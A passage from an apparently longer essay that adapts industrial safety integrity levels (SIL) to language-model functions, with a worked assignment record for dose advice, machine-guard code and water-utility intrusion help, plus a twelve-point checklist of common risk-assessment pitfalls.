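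Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the risk from such attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, and estimated how AI changes each factor. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Language models playing the role of experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios, including attacks on infrastructure.

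In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts, a difference of at least one SIL. The calculation is even harder for an attack that has never happened, because the number of attackers starts at zero. Multiplying zero by AI's effect still gives zero, so the analyst has to choose an absolute number with almost nothing to base it on. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is a good reason to make estimates but doesn't justify using them to assign a SIL.

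The developer therefore adopts the default tier, SIL 3, which was the cheapest default in the earlier cost example, and checks separately whether it needs SIL 4. As with any function that guards against attackers, SIL 3 sets an amount of work rather than a failure rate.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that don't depend on probabilities, such as making a system stronger than necessary, having it fail safely, and dividing it into compartments. The developer could apply them by blocking security-related requests whenever the filter is down, limiting advanced security features to vetted customers, and testing with simulated attackers who know how the safeguards work.

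The higher default still seems right. The developer could argue for a lower one because Dragos found that the intruder relied on known techniques and that current models offer no novel capability against control systems. But a model can make attacks more common without offering new capabilities. Dragos also found that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours and drew the intruder's attention to control systems they hadn't been looking for.

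### The assignment record

The developer puts the results in one record, dated 5 December 2026.

| | Medicine dose | Machine guard | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Keep dangerous doses from users | Write code that the integrator will verify | Withhold help with intrusions |
| Required level | SIL 2, by analogy | Set by the integrator; model graded as a T3 tool | SIL 3, by default |
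| Demonstrated capability | None | None; the integrator relies on its own verification | None |
| Assumptions | The four input figures and a target of one serious harm a year | At least one check doesn't depend on the model | The developer hosts the model, and customers can't switch off the filter |
| Exclusions | Prescribing software, which needs its own analysis | Changing the guard's code while the press is in service | Downloadable weights and vetted security testers, which need separate records |
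| Evidence | Usage data for the share of dose questions; none yet for the error and harm rates | The integrator's reviews, tests and trial | Incident reports; simulated attacks still to come |
| Expires | 5 June 2027, or at 2.7 billion conversations a day | With each new model version | 5 March 2027, or after a relevant incident |

At the limit of 2.7 billion conversations, expected harms reach about 1,000 a year and the dose function moves to SIL 3. The entries for doses and intrusions also expire with any new version of the model. Industrial plants follow similar rules. Lundteigen describes engineers regularly recalculating failure rates from operating data, and notes that even a changed setpoint may require them to revise the hazard analysis.

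Because the dose and intrusion functions share the same weights, the developer has to train and test those weights to SIL 3, the stricter of the two levels.

### A reviewer's checklist

Real safety studies often contain basic mistakes. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* illustrates common ones with 26 case studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) examines studies that British fuel sites submitted after the Buncefield disaster of December 2005, when a gasoline tank overfilled and the vapor exploded. Many of the same mistakes could occur in the record above, and a reviewer should look for them.

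1. **Nobody knows where a number came from.** The 1 percent chance that a dangerous error causes serious harm has no source. Chambers and Pearson mention an engineer who knew only that his company had always used its error probabilities.
2. **The data come from a different setting.** The 2 percent rate for answers about nerve damage isn't a rate for dose errors. Some fuel sites took their ignition probabilities from blowouts on offshore platforms.
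3. **The analyst multiplies checks that may fail together.** Crediting the filter and the second model with a combined factor of 100 assumes that their misses are unrelated. One fuel site multiplied two operators' error rates of 0.001 to get one in a million, although the operators worked together.
4. **The same protection counts twice.** The 1 percent harm rate already includes users who notice a wrong dose, so the developer can't also take credit for their vigilance. Some fuel sites used low staffing to reduce both the chance that someone was present and the chance that a person who was present would die.
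5. **The target is missing or vague.** Without the target of one serious harm a year, 365 harms don't translate into any level. The target should name the harm, the people at risk and whether it applies to one person or everyone.
6. **The record reports only one kind of risk.** A developer that looked only at the average user would stop at SIL 1 and accept 36.5 serious harms a year.
7. **A small change would alter the level.** The required reduction for one person is exactly 10, and the total reaches SIL 3 once the error rate exceeds one in 3,650. The record should say so.
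8. **The definition of the item lowers the level.** Rating the whole assistant instead of the dose function turns ASIL D into ASIL B without making anyone safer.
9. **An attack has a precise frequency.** Any exact yearly rate for AI-assisted intrusions into water utilities needs much better evidence than the Monterrey case.
10. **The record shows a required level but no demonstrated capability.** A buyer could mistake "SIL 2" for an achievement if the word "none" didn't appear below it.
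11. **Nothing would make the record expire.** If use grew to 3 billion conversations a day, the dose function would need SIL 3, but an undated record would still show SIL 2.
12. **Nobody independent has checked it.** Chambers and Pearson recommend a reviewer who took no part in the study, and found that none of the fuel sites' teams listed a human factors specialist. For the dose function, the reviewers should include a pharmacist who can judge which errors are dangerous.
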